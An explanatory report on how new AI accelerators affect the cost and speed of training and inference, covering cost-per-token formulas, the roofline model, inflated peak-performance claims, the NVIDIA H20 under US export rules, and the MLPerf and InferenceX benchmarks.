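# New AI hardware: announced breakthroughs and measured gains in cost, reliability and integration

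## What determines the cost of AI work

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic in AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units, or GPUs. Google designs its own, called the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. New generations come out about once a year, and the maker usually says each is several times faster or cheaper to use than the last. This section explains what has to be true of a new machine for AI work to become cheaper or faster.

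Amazon announced Trainium3SR on December 1, 2026. The new system pairs the existing Trainium3 chip with a second chip that keeps its data in very fast memory on the chip itself. Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference and introduces advances*, reported that Amazon's language model Ergo writes 400 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the pair, a 5.5-fold gain at peak. These speeds don't show whether an answer also costs less. That depends on what the pair costs per hour, how many people it can serve at once at that speed, and how much time is lost to breakdowns.

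### Machines, training and inference

The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so operators link many together. NVIDIA's H100, which data centres installed in large numbers from 2023, usually sits in a server with seven others. The newer GB200 NVL72 is a rack-scale system, a cabinet of 72 Blackwell-generation GPUs that NVIDIA sells and customers run as one machine. NVIDIA describes the later GB300 NVL72 as a rack-scale system too, with 72 GPUs on one network inside the rack and 288 gigabytes of memory per GPU.

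The accelerators that share the fastest links form a scale-up domain, which can act almost as one large chip. Its size matters because the links outside it are so much slower. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, put the links inside an NVL72 rack at 900 gigabytes per second for each GPU in each direction, and the usual network between servers at 50 to 100. (InferenceX is a public benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis runs.)

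Accelerators either train models or run them. During training, they process billions or trillions of tokens of text and repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model. During inference, they use the finished model to answer requests. Erdil (2025) notes in *Inference economics of language models* that the total cost of running a model has become comparable to the cost of training it, and in some cases exceeds it.

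Inference has two phases, each limited by a different part of the hardware. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the prompt. It can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel, so the limit is how fast it does arithmetic. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters and its stored record of the conversation from memory again, but it does fairly little arithmetic with them. Decode is therefore limited by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second the chip can read from its own memory. This explains why Amazon uses Trainium3 for prefill and the chip with the fast memory for decode.

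### Speed for one user and output for all

Erdil works out the simplest case, in which one chip holds the whole model and the conversations are short. Let the model have N parameters of p bytes each, let the chip have memory bandwidth B and a peak speed of C operations per second, and let it answer b requests at once. Then:

> time to write one token for every user = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

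The first quantity is the time it takes to read all the parameters once. The second is the time for the arithmetic, at 2 operations per parameter for each token. As long as reading takes longer than the arithmetic, adding users takes no extra time, because the chip reads the parameters once and uses them for all of them. The two times are equal when b = p × C ÷ (2B).

The cloud company DataCrunch lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic (one byte per parameter) and 3,352 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. At those rates, calculation takes as long as reading the model from memory when the chip handles about 295 requests at once. For a small model of 8 billion parameters, one step takes about 2.4 milliseconds, so each user receives about 420 tokens per second whether the chip is serving one person or 295. Each token therefore costs 295 times as much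 when the chip serves only one person. Actual services fall well short of this ideal because long conversations also take up memory and bandwidth, but the reason for serving people in large batches is the same.

The 420 tokens per second that each user sees is the system's interactivity. The total for all users, here about 124,000 tokens per second, is its throughput. To raise interactivity beyond what one chip allows, an operator spreads the model over more chips, so that each has less to read, and gives each user a larger share of the machine, which raises the cost per token. In data from Patel and colleagues, running the model DeepSeek R1 on NVIDIA's B200 chips cost about $0.56 per million output tokens at 50 tokens per second per user and around $4 at 125, or about seven times the cost for 2.5 times the speed. They argue that Anthropic's "fast mode", which sold roughly 2.5 times the speed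 for 6 to 12 times the price, required no new hardware.

So being faster and being cheaper are different claims, and an operator can trade one for the other without buying new hardware. Amazon now has a machine for each. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that the ordinary Trainium3 beats the GB300 on performance per dollar in SemiAnalysis's benchmark, and describes Trainium3SR as a system for generating answers with low delay.

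Spending more on chips speeds up answers only up to a point. When more chips share an AI model, each one reads its part sooner, but the chips must keep exchanging intermediate results. In Erdil's analysis, the delay from these exchanges grows with the square root of the number of chips. Past some number, adding chips makes each user's answer slower, so a given model on given hardware has a maximum speed.

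### The cost formula

Three quantities determine what a token costs:

> cost per useful token = hourly cost ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second while running × share of paid time spent on useful work)

The hourly cost is usually the total cost of ownership (TCO), which is the purchase price spread over the machine's life, plus power, building and operating costs. A customer who rents also pays the owner's profit margin. The last term covers everything that keeps a paid-for machine from doing useful work, such as breakdowns, restarts, repeated work and waiting for jobs.

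Tokens per second break down further:

> tokens per second = peak FLOP/s × utilisation ÷ operations per token

Peak FLOP/s is the number of arithmetic operations a chip could do per second if it never had to wait for data. Utilisation is the share of that peak used for the model's own arithmetic, and it is always below 100%, often far below. In the example of the small model with a single user, it is about 0.3%. Doubling the chip's peak speed without changing its memory would halve utilisation in that example and leave the user's tokens per second unchanged.

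NVIDIA published almost the same equation in an April 2026 post, dividing the cost of a GPU-hour by the tokens the GPU delivers in an hour. The equation has no separate term for lost time. The number of "delivered" tokens could already reflect lost time, but the post takes some of its figures from the InferenceX benchmark, and Patel and colleagues say their cost calculations from that benchmark leave out downtime and idle capacity.

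Goodput is engineers' term for the useful work done per unit of paid time. In *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025) measure it on Google's TPUs as the product of three fractions: how often a job has all the resources it needs, how often it makes progress once it has them, and how close the running program comes to the hardware's top speed. The first two multiplied together give the share of useful time, and the third is related to utilisation. Because the fractions multiply, losses that look ordinary can add up to a large one. For example, hypothetical fractions of 95%, 90% and 50% would leave 43% of the ideal output.

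As an example of the formula, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, priced the training of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on 128 H100s. They assumed $1.42 per GPU-hour, excluding any rental margin, and reported 39.5% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic with December 2024 software.

- Each GPU does 39.5% of 1,979 trillion operations per second, or about 782 trillion.
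- Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token by the usual rule of thumb: 2 to run the model forward, as in inference, and about 4 to work out how to adjust it. With 175 billion parameters, that is 1.05 trillion operations per token.
- Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 744 tokens per second, or 2.68 million per hour.
- At $1.42 per hour, a million tokens cost 53 cents.

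Patel and Nishball calculate 54.2 cents. The rule of six leaves out the operations that compare each token with earlier ones, which probably account for the one-cent difference. At that price, the 300 billion tokens of GPT-3's original training would cost about $162,000. That covers one successful run but not the failed runs and experiments before it.

Higher utilisation doesn't always mean more work. In 16-bit arithmetic the same machines reached 54% utilisation, but their peak speed was half that in 8-bit, so they did about a third less work per hour. Software matters as much as many hardware upgrades do. In January 2024 the same kind of chip reached only 29.5% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, at 72 cents per million tokens, and better software alone cut that cost by a quarter within the year. Anyone who compares a new system with "the H100" therefore has to specify the H100's software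 version and settings.

Electricity is a small part of the cost. Patel and Nishball put energy use at 2.46 joules per token, or 0.68 kilowatt-hours per million tokens. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about 5 of the 54 cents. A chip that does twice as much work per watt would save perhaps 3 cents in electricity per million tokens. The gain is worth much more to an operator whose site cannot get more power, because the chip's efficiency then limits how many tokens the site can produce.

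The cost is 54 cents only if the machines do useful work for every paid hour. If they do useful work for 90% of those hours, the cost is 60 cents.

The formula compares machines fairly when both run the same model at the same quality. It uses tokens as a proxy for finished work, but two tokens are worth the same only if they come from equally good models. Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same task. Arithmetic with fewer bits is faster but can reduce accuracy. Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 scored very slightly higher at 8 bits than at 4 on a test of simple mathematics problems, though they consider the test too easy to show much.

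### When a more expensive machine lowers the cost

A new machine lowers the cost of a token only if its useful output rises by a larger factor than its hourly cost does. This break-even rule follows from the formula.

In August 2025, Patel and Nishball estimated that the hourly total cost of ownership per GPU was about 1.6 times as high for the GB200 NVL72 as for the H100. The GB200 therefore has to be at least 1.6 times as fast before its owner gains anything. By their estimate, a large cloud company paid about $250,000 for an H100 server with its share of networking and storage, or some $31,000 per GPU, and about $3.9 million for a GB200 rack, or $54,000 per GPU. The newer chip also draws 1,200 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. The ratio was still 1.6 in July 2026, based on the hourly costs of $1.86 for the GB200 and $1.17 for the H100 used in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance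 per Dollar*.

A machine can be much faster than its predecessor and still offer little improvement in performance per dollar. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, judged that the H100 was at first a poor improvement over the older A100 by this measure, because the price had risen so much.

The required speed-up of 1.6 holds only if both machines spend the same share of paid time on useful work. New systems often do worse at first. If, for illustration, the old machines do useful work 95% of the time and the new ones 80%, the required speed-up rises to 1.6 × 0.95 ÷ 0.80 = 1.9. A system 1.8 times as fast would then appear cheaper in a benchmark but make finished work more expensive.

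A drop in the useful share matters less when the speed-up is large. In inference with DeepSeek R1, at 54 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis measured about 6,310 tokens per second for each GB200 and 554 for each H100. Under the formula, a million tokens costs 8.2 cents on the GB200 and 59 cents on the H100, a sevenfold difference. If the GB200's useful share fell from 95% to 80%, its cost per token would still be about a sixth of the H100's. With a speed-up close to 1.6, the same drop would determine whether the new machine is cheaper.

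The gain also varies with the speed users want. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* puts the GB200 rack at $5.92 per million tokens when it runs the newer model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens per second per user. That is nearly three times the cost on B200s, chips of the same generation in ordinary eight-GPU servers. Patel and colleagues had seen the same pattern with DeepSeek R1, and they attribute it to the small batches that high speeds require. The work then fits within eight GPUs, so a scale-up domain of 72 adds little.

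### Two views of what new hardware does for AI

On one view, the formula accounts for everything new hardware contributes to AI progress. An old accelerator can in principle carry out any calculation that a new one can, and a company that wants to finish a training run sooner can buy more of the old ones. A new system therefore speeds up AI only to the extent that it lowers the hourly cost per unit of work, breaks down less, or works better with the software, network, power supply, cooling and models around it (what engineers call integration). NVIDIA, a hardware vendor, takes a version of this view in its April 2026 post, calling peak performance per dollar and the price of a GPU-hour "merely input metrics" and treating cost per token as the measure that counts. Wongpanich and colleagues, writing as operators, similarly argue that peak speed is useful for judging a chip but inadequate for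 judging a fleet. If this view is right, a chip with excellent specifications but poor software should do very little to speed up AI.

The other view is that some designs change which models people can build or serve. Amazon promised in December 2025 that Trainium3 would enable "entirely new categories of interactive content". Such promises are easy to make, but there is a serious argument behind them. Because of Erdil's top speed, buying more of the old chips does not always help, and a product that needs a higher speed has to wait for different hardware. In SemiAnalysis's test with DeepSeek V4 Pro, AMD's MI355X could not reach 200 tokens per second per user, so it has no cost per token to compare at that speed. In a second test, which imitates long sessions with AI agents, the B200, B300 and GB300 NVL72 could not reach that speed either.

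Hardware may also influence how teams design models. Wongpanich and colleagues give the example of the SparseCore, a unit that Google added to its fourth-generation TPU for models with very large lookup tables. Teams building such models would then be likely to choose table dimensions that suit it. A model designed this way might never have existed without the hardware, and a cost comparison on existing models would not capture that effect.

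The two views are closer than they first appear, because someone who holds the first can argue that an unreachable speed is just an infinite cost, and that "impossible" in this industry generally means "too expensive to bother with". But if every limit counts as a cost, the first view is true by definition and no evidence could count for or against it. The substantive disagreement is about whether the designers of particular models made different design choices because of a machine, and whether older machines could have trained and served those models at a price somebody would have paid.

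## What specifications can and cannot show

The first public evidence about a new chip is usually its specification sheet, which the maker can publish months before any customer has run a model on it. The most prominent number is normally peak FLOP/s. Engineers calculate it by multiplying the number of arithmetic units on the chip by the operations each can do per clock cycle and by the number of cycles per second. Peak FLOP/s can rise a great deal without the chip running a model correspondingly faster.

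### How peak figures rise

NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, with an asterisk. Another datasheet for the same chip (NVIDIA, 2024) explains that the starred figures assume "sparsity" and are half as high without it. The 16-bit figure without sparsity is therefore about 989 trillion. In 8-bit arithmetic, the figure is 3,958 trillion with sparsity and 1,979 trillion without it, so "1,979 trillion" can refer to either 16-bit operations with sparsity or 8-bit operations without it.

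Sparsity here means that half the numbers in a calculation are zero, so the chip can skip multiplying by them. NVIDIA's version, 2:4 sparsity, requires two of every four neighbouring values to be zero, and the peak figure counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. NVIDIA introduced it for model weights (parameters) in its Ampere generation, which includes the A100. To use it, developers had to remove half of a model's weights and retrain it. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, write that for this reason "nobody used it". That may be a slight exaggeration, but the figure without sparsity is the safer one unless a model's developer says the model uses sparsity. NVIDIA's new Rubin generation applies the same pattern to the intermediate results that a model computes as it runs. This avoids the retraining, but NVIDIA has published no data on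 how it affects accuracy.

Peak speed also rises when a chip uses shorter numbers. A circuit that multiplies short numbers is smaller and uses less energy than one that multiplies longer numbers, so more of the smaller circuits fit on a chip. *Hardware for Deep Learning*, by NVIDIA's chief scientist Bill Dally (2023), gives the energy for multiplying two 32-bit integers as 3.1 picojoules and for two 8-bit integers as 0.2, about a sixteenth as much. On the H100, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the peak speed. The Blackwell generation added 4-bit arithmetic, which doubles it again.

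Unlike sparsity, shorter numbers have been useful in practice. A model with 4-bit parameters takes up a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one, so a chip can read it four times as fast, whatever the chip's peak speed. Rubin can go a little further and store each parameter as a 3-bit position in a table of eight values. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that the 2.8 trillion parameters of the model Kimi K3 would then take up about 1,094 gigabytes instead of 1,488, and would fit in the memory of four GPUs instead of six. But shorter numbers are less precise, and the new format is not automatically more accurate than NVIDIA's 4-bit formats. Comparing a 4-bit peak speed with a 16-bit one assumes that the model works about equally well in both, which only tests of the model can establish.

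### NVIDIA's thousandfold gain

NVIDIA says that the inference performance of a single GPU rose 1,000-fold in a decade. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, NVIDIA's own account of Dally's 2023 talk, gives four factors that multiply to 1,000:

- **Number formats, 16-fold.** The chips went from 32-bit arithmetic to a mix of 16 and 8 bits.
- **Specialised instructions, 12.5-fold.** One instruction now tells the chip to multiply whole blocks of numbers.
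- **Manufacturing, 2.5-fold.** This is the gain from moving from a 28-nanometre process to a 5-nanometre one.
- **Sparsity, twofold.**

The specialised instructions help because the chip uses a fixed amount of energy to fetch each instruction, decode it and collect the numbers it needs. In Dally's figures, this overhead is about 20 times the energy of the arithmetic itself for a simple multiply-and-add, but only about a fifth of the energy of the arithmetic for an instruction that multiplies blocks of numbers. AI models mostly do this kind of multiplication, so they gain much more than programs that do not.

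The thousandfold figure compares peak speeds. Dally's chart begins with the K20X of 2012 at 3.94 trillion operations per second and ends with the H100 at 4,000 trillion. The axis is labeled as 8-bit integer operations, but the K20X figure is for 32-bit arithmetic and the H100 figure includes sparsity. For a model that doesn't use sparsity, the gain in peak speed is about 500-fold, half the charted figure. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H100 does 67 trillion operations per second, only 17 times as many as the K20X. That greatly understates progress in AI chips, because hardly anyone would run a language model on an H100 in 32-bit arithmetic.

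A year later, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) raised the total to 5,000-fold over twelve years. The newest chip on its chart, Blackwell's B200, has a peak of 20,000 trillion operations per second, five times the H100's. By Dally's factors, 4-bit arithmetic doubles the speed. Using more silicon doubles it again, since a B200 consists of two of the largest dies (single pieces of silicon) that a factory can make. Better manufacturing contributes a factor of about 1.2. Dally puts the twelve-year gain in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold, a quarter of the gain in peak speed.

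Peaks can also rise by adding up more chips. Dally's slides give the GB200 NVL72 rack a total of 1.4 exaFLOP/s for inference, or about 1.4 million trillion operations per second. That is roughly 1,450 times the ordinary 16-bit peak of one H100. Removing one difference at a time shows where the ratio comes from:

| What the figure counts | Peak, in trillions of operations per second |
|---|---|
| 72 GPUs, 4-bit, with sparsity | 1,440,000 |
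| One GPU, 4-bit, with sparsity | 20,000 |
| One GPU, 4-bit, without sparsity | 10,000 |
| One GPU, 8-bit, without sparsity | 5,000 |
| One GPU, 16-bit, without sparsity | 2,500 |
| One H100, 16-bit, without sparsity | 989 |

Measured the same way, the newer GPU has about 2.5 times the H100's peak performance, and it uses two dies to reach that figure. The rack total is a sum of GPU peaks, so it also doesn't account for time GPUs spend waiting for each other. Much of the engineering in a rack-scale system goes into shortening those waits, but the total would be the same even if the links between the GPUs were slow.

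Supercomputer researchers knew these methods decades ago. In *Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses*, Bailey (1991), then at a NASA research centre, wrote joke instructions for colleagues with disappointing results. Bailey advised them to compare their own 32-bit results with other people's 64-bit results, to project results from a small machine to a full-sized one, and to choose an obsolete system as the baseline. If they had to give speed per dollar, they should use peak speed instead of sustained speed.

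Bailey (2009), in *Misleading Performance Claims in Parallel Computations*, explained that this criticism was aimed mainly at scientists, though many readers took it as an attack on computer makers. He gave real cases from peer-reviewed papers. One chart made a parallel computer look far faster than a conventional supercomputer, but in the raw data the supercomputer was faster at every problem size except the largest, where its time was an estimate for unoptimised code. Another paper, which won an award, did not state its arithmetic precision where a reader would look for it. Bailey worked out that it was 32-bit from a remark that each number took up four bytes.

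Bailey accepted 32-bit figures if authors disclosed the precision and explained why it was enough for the problem. NVIDIA's datasheets disclose the format and the sparsity, but they can't show why 8 or 4 bits are enough, because the answer differs from model to model.

### The roofline model

Even a peak without sparsity, in a format that suits the model, is only one of the limits on a chip's speed. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, combined it with memory bandwidth in one formula:

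> attainable speed = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

A program's operations per byte is the number of calculations it does for each byte it moves to or from the chip's main memory. A program with a low value spends most of its time waiting for data, so bandwidth alone limits its attainable speed. As the value rises, attainable speed rises until the arithmetic units are fully busy, and then stays flat. On a graph, the sloping line meets the flat one at the ridge point, which is the lowest number of operations per byte at which a program could reach the chip's peak speed.

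Williams and colleagues compared two AMD processors. The Opteron X4 had slightly more than four times the peak speed of the older X2, but it fitted the same socket and had the same memory bandwidth. Its ridge point, the minimum number of operations per byte a program needs to reach peak speed, was 4.4, compared with 1.0 for the X2. A program that did one operation per byte or fewer could therefore gain nothing from the higher peak.

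A chip with a higher peak can even run some programs more slowly. Of the four machines in the study, Intel's Xeon had the highest peak, at 75 billion operations per second, but it moved only 5.9 gigabytes per second in a standard memory test. IBM's Cell had a peak of 29 billion and moved 47 gigabytes per second. One test program multiplies a large table of numbers, most of them zero, by a single column, and does at most a quarter of an operation per byte. The formula gives a ceiling for this program of about 1.5 billion operations per second on the Xeon and nearly 12 billion on the Cell.

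A language model that writes one answer at a time does a similar kind of multiplication. For an H100 and a model with 16-bit parameters, the calculation is:

- For each token, the chip reads every parameter, which takes up 2 bytes, and does 2 operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. That is 1 operation per byte.
- The memory supplies 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so the chip can do at most 3.35 trillion operations per second.
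- The peak is 989 trillion, so the chip reaches at most 0.34% of it.
- To reach the peak, it would need 989 ÷ 3.35, or about 295 operations per byte.

Erdil's formula for inference is a version of the same model. With 16-bit parameters, each extra request adds 1 operation per byte, so an H100 reaches its ridge point at about 295 simultaneous requests. Training and reading long prompts also put a chip on the flat part of the roof, because the chip uses each parameter for hundreds or thousands of tokens at a time.

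Memory bandwidth has risen much more slowly than advertised peak performance. Dally's 2022 slides for the ACM, a computing society, list a bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second for the A100, and the 2024 slides list 8 terabytes per second for the B200. Bandwidth therefore rose fourfold between the two chips, while the peak on Dally's chart rose 16-fold.

### The H20 and the US export rules

US export rules relied on peak figures, and the H20, a chip that NVIDIA designed for China, exposed the weakness of that approach. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, tightened the rules a year later. Their main measure is total processing performance, or TPP, which is the peak in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of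 bits in each operation. TPP already corrects for two of the ways in which peaks rise, because a chip that doubles its peak by halving the bits gets the same score, and the score does not count sparsity.

The H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, far above the threshold of 4,800 that Guru3D cites. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores* gives the H20's 16-bit peak as 148 trillion, so its TPP is 2,368. The rules also covered performance density, or TPP divided by the chip's area. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) lists a density of 2.9 for the H20 and 19.4 for the H100. By either measure, the H20 looks like about 15% of an H100.

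But the H20 has a memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second, 19% more than the H100, and the same 900-gigabyte-per-second links to other GPUs. The roofline model gives these ceilings for 16-bit parameters and short conversations:

| Requests at once | H100, trillions of operations per second | H20, trillions of operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 54 | 64 |
| 44 | 147 | 148 |
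| 128 | 429 | 148 |
| 300 | 989 | 148 |

The H20 has a higher ceiling than the H100 when handling up to about 44 requests at once. Before the H20 went into mass production, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) similarly wrote that it was over 20% faster than the H100 in language-model inference. The H20 also has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, which leaves more room for users' conversations.

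For training, or for serving hundreds of people per chip, the H100's maximum speed is 6.7 times the H20's. TPP was therefore a reasonable guide to the H20's usefulness for training, but a poor guide to how fast it could write answers. Using TPP to judge that speed became a more serious mistake as the cost of inference grew to rival that of training.

Later rules took memory into account. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI accelerators use. On April 9, 2025 the government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. According to the company's filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", and the government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. NVIDIA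 took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025). In late July the administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all (Fortune, 2025).

The current thresholds come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), which allows case-by-case review of exports to China if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. If a chip exceeds either limit, the bureau presumes that it will refuse. Because the rule limits both parts of the roofline, a designer can no longer make up for low peak performance with unlimited bandwidth.

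The limits are well above the H20's specifications. NVIDIA lists the H200, one of the rule's two examples, with the same peak performance as the H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. Its speed ceiling for a single answer is 43% above the H100's and 20% above the H20's. The other example, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6 terabytes per second, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. Both figures are just inside the limits, which suggests that officials chose the chips before setting the thresholds. President Trump had already announced the H200 decision in December 2025, a month before the rule.

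The rule also caps a product's shipments to China at half of its shipments to US customers, and requires an independent American laboratory to test samples and confirm the specifications. The laboratory must also check the speed of the links between chips and the amount of memory, although the rule sets no threshold for either.

By mid-November 2026, NVIDIA had nevertheless stopped shipping Hopper-generation chips (the H100, H200 and H20) to China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that licensed sales there were $2.4 billion in the company's third quarter. Another Commerce Department rule took effect on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The rule also covers access to chips outside China's own data centres. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions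 on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes restrictions on sales to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes, and licence requirements for five more countries.

### Ceilings and actual speeds

The roofline model can show that a claim is impossible as stated. Suppose a company says that one H100 generates 1,000 tokens per second for a single user, running a language model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters. The parameters take up 16 gigabytes, and the chip can read them at most 209 times per second. If it has to read all of them for every token, it can generate at most 209 tokens per second, whatever software it runs.

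The company's measurement may still be accurate. It may have used numbers with fewer bits, run the model on several chips, or added up the output for several users. It may also have used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so one reading of the parameters yields more than one token. These techniques are legitimate, but a buyer needs to know which ones the company used and whether the older system in the comparison used them too.

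A high ceiling is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that any program gets near it. Williams and colleagues calculated that the Opteron X2, with a peak of 17.6 billion operations per second, could reach only 8.8 billion on a program with an unfavourable mix of additions and multiplications, and only 2.2 billion if the program also failed to use the chip's parallel instructions. Better software also improved the H100's result in the GPT-3 training test without any change in the chip's specifications.

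The bandwidth on a specification sheet can also be well above what a chip achieves. The Xeon in the roofline study could in theory read 21.3 gigabytes per second from memory, more than three times the 5.9 it reached in the test. Williams and colleagues therefore used measured bandwidth for their ceilings. The H100 and H20 figures above use NVIDIA's listed bandwidth, so real speeds will be lower, and the H20's 19% advantage holds only if both chips fall short by about the same proportion.

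The basic roofline also leaves out memory capacity and the links between chips. A model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, so it doesn't fit on a single 80-gigabyte H100, though the roofline still gives a speed for it. The operator has to split the model between chips, and the roofline doesn't include the time the chips take to exchange results.

A specification sheet may list features that no software uses yet. Ibarra and colleagues found no sign that the cloud company CoreWeave had used Rubin's new form of sparsity in its early tests with DeepSeek R1. The chip had the circuits for it, but nobody appeared to have written well-tuned programs to use them.

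## Benchmark comparisons of old and new systems

People measure how close a machine comes to its theoretical top speed by timing a program on it. A benchmark is a program, or a set of programs, that people agree to use for this so they can compare results. But each result depends on the software as well as the machine, and when a new machine is compared with an old one, programmers have often spent much more time on the software for one than for the other.

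### GPUs and CPUs in 2010

By 2010, many researchers had reported that GPUs ran certain programs 10 to 1,000 times as fast as ordinary processors (CPUs). In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010) checked these claims by running 14 small tasks on an NVIDIA GTX280 GPU and an Intel Core i7-960 CPU. They tuned the code for both chips themselves or used the best versions they could find. On average, the GPU was 2.5 times as fast.

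| Task | Earlier claim for the GPU | After tuning both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating a fluid | 114-fold | 5.0-fold |
| Pricing options by random sampling | 50-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Multiplying a table of mostly zeros by a column | 50-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Fourier transforms | 40-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Counting values into a histogram | 40-fold | 1.8-fold |

Some earlier studies used a laptop CPU as the baseline, and many compared carefully optimised GPU code with unoptimised CPU code. When both were optimised, the results were close to what the specifications would suggest. The GPU had between four and five times the CPU's memory bandwidth, and it ran the two tasks limited only by bandwidth 5.0 and 5.3 times as fast. It was slower than the CPU on two tasks and more than ten times as fast on only one, detecting collisions between objects, where it could use circuits designed for drawing textures.

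All the authors worked at Intel, which sold CPUs. A blogger, mrb, objected that the GTX280 was two years old and two generations behind, while the CPU was recent. The objection is fair, since a newer GPU would have done better. But Lee and colleagues also left out the time needed to copy data to and from the GPU, which helped the GPU. Neither choice comes close to explaining the difference between 2.5-fold and 100-fold. Researchers outside Intel also questioned the claims. HPCwire's *GPU Computing II* (2010) covered the study together with *On the Limits of GPU Acceleration*, a comparison by five researchers at Georgia Tech.

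### MLPerf Training

MLPerf, which the industry consortium MLCommons runs, is the closest thing AI has to an official benchmark. Each MLPerf Training test consists of a model, a dataset and a quality target, such as a certain level of error on data the model hasn't trained on. The result is the time a system takes to reach the target.

If the benchmark counted tokens per second, a company could raise its score by using numbers with very few bits, even if the model then learned less from each token. Measuring the training time needed to reach a fixed quality mostly removes that incentive, because a model that learns less per token needs more tokens. Chance also affects how quickly a model learns, so companies run each test several times, and the score is the average after dropping the fastest and slowest runs.

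Companies that take part have to share their code. They review each other's submissions and can raise objections before MLCommons publishes the results. In the closed division, everyone trains the same model in essentially the same way, so the differences come from the hardware and the software that runs it. In the open division, companies may change the model or the training method, which makes their results much harder to compare. Labels show whether a system is already available to customers, a preview, or a research machine.

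Participants supply their own machines and engineers, so a result shows what a system can do when its maker has worked hard on that test. A company has less reason to keep tuning a product it is about to replace. Part of the difference between a new chip's result and an old chip's last entry may therefore come from a year or two of software improvements.

MLPerf doesn't report prices. A company can get the shortest time by using more chips, so a buyer has to compare systems of similar size and find the hourly costs elsewhere. Hardware failures also have little effect on the results. Large systems finish many of the tests in minutes, whereas training a leading model can take months. If a machine fails during a test, its owner can repair it and try again before the deadline.

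### InferenceX

InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis launched in October 2025 as InferenceMAX, measures how fast and how cheaply machines run finished models. A test works as follows:

1. SemiAnalysis picks a model, a number format and a length for the prompts and answers. A common choice, "8k/1k", means about 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of answer.
2. Engineers write configurations for each machine. These specify the serving software, the number of GPUs and how the GPUs share the model.
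3. The benchmark runs each configuration with different numbers of simultaneous requests. It records tokens per second for each user (interactivity) and for each GPU (throughput).
4. The best results form a curve of throughput against interactivity. On one such curve in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, going from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cuts each GPU's output from about 5,900 to 200.
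5. Dividing the GPU's estimated hourly cost by its hourly output gives the cost per token.

SemiAnalysis compares two machines at the same interactivity, estimating values between the measured points on each curve. Its standard cost per token counts both prompt and answer tokens. In the 8k/1k test, about eight of every nine tokens are prompt tokens, so this cost is much lower than the cost per output token.

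The benchmark is rerun when a configuration changes or new software comes out. This is an advantage over a one-off test because software changes much more often than chips do. In SemiAnalysis's tests of the model Kimi K2.5, new software raised the throughput of AMD's MI355X from 348.5 to 2,687 tokens per second per GPU in 25 days in March 2026. At the start of the month, a buyer would have thought the chip was nearly unusable for this model. After the increase, its maximum throughput was about two-thirds that of an ordinary B200 server.

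The benchmark depends on the companies whose products it tests, although SemiAnalysis describes it as neutral. Patel and colleagues thank NVIDIA for access to its newest racks and to servers with every GPU model it had produced in four years. NVIDIA's engineers helped check and optimise the configurations for both old and new chips, and dozens of AMD engineers also contributed. Outsiders can check much of the work because the code is open and the test runs are public.

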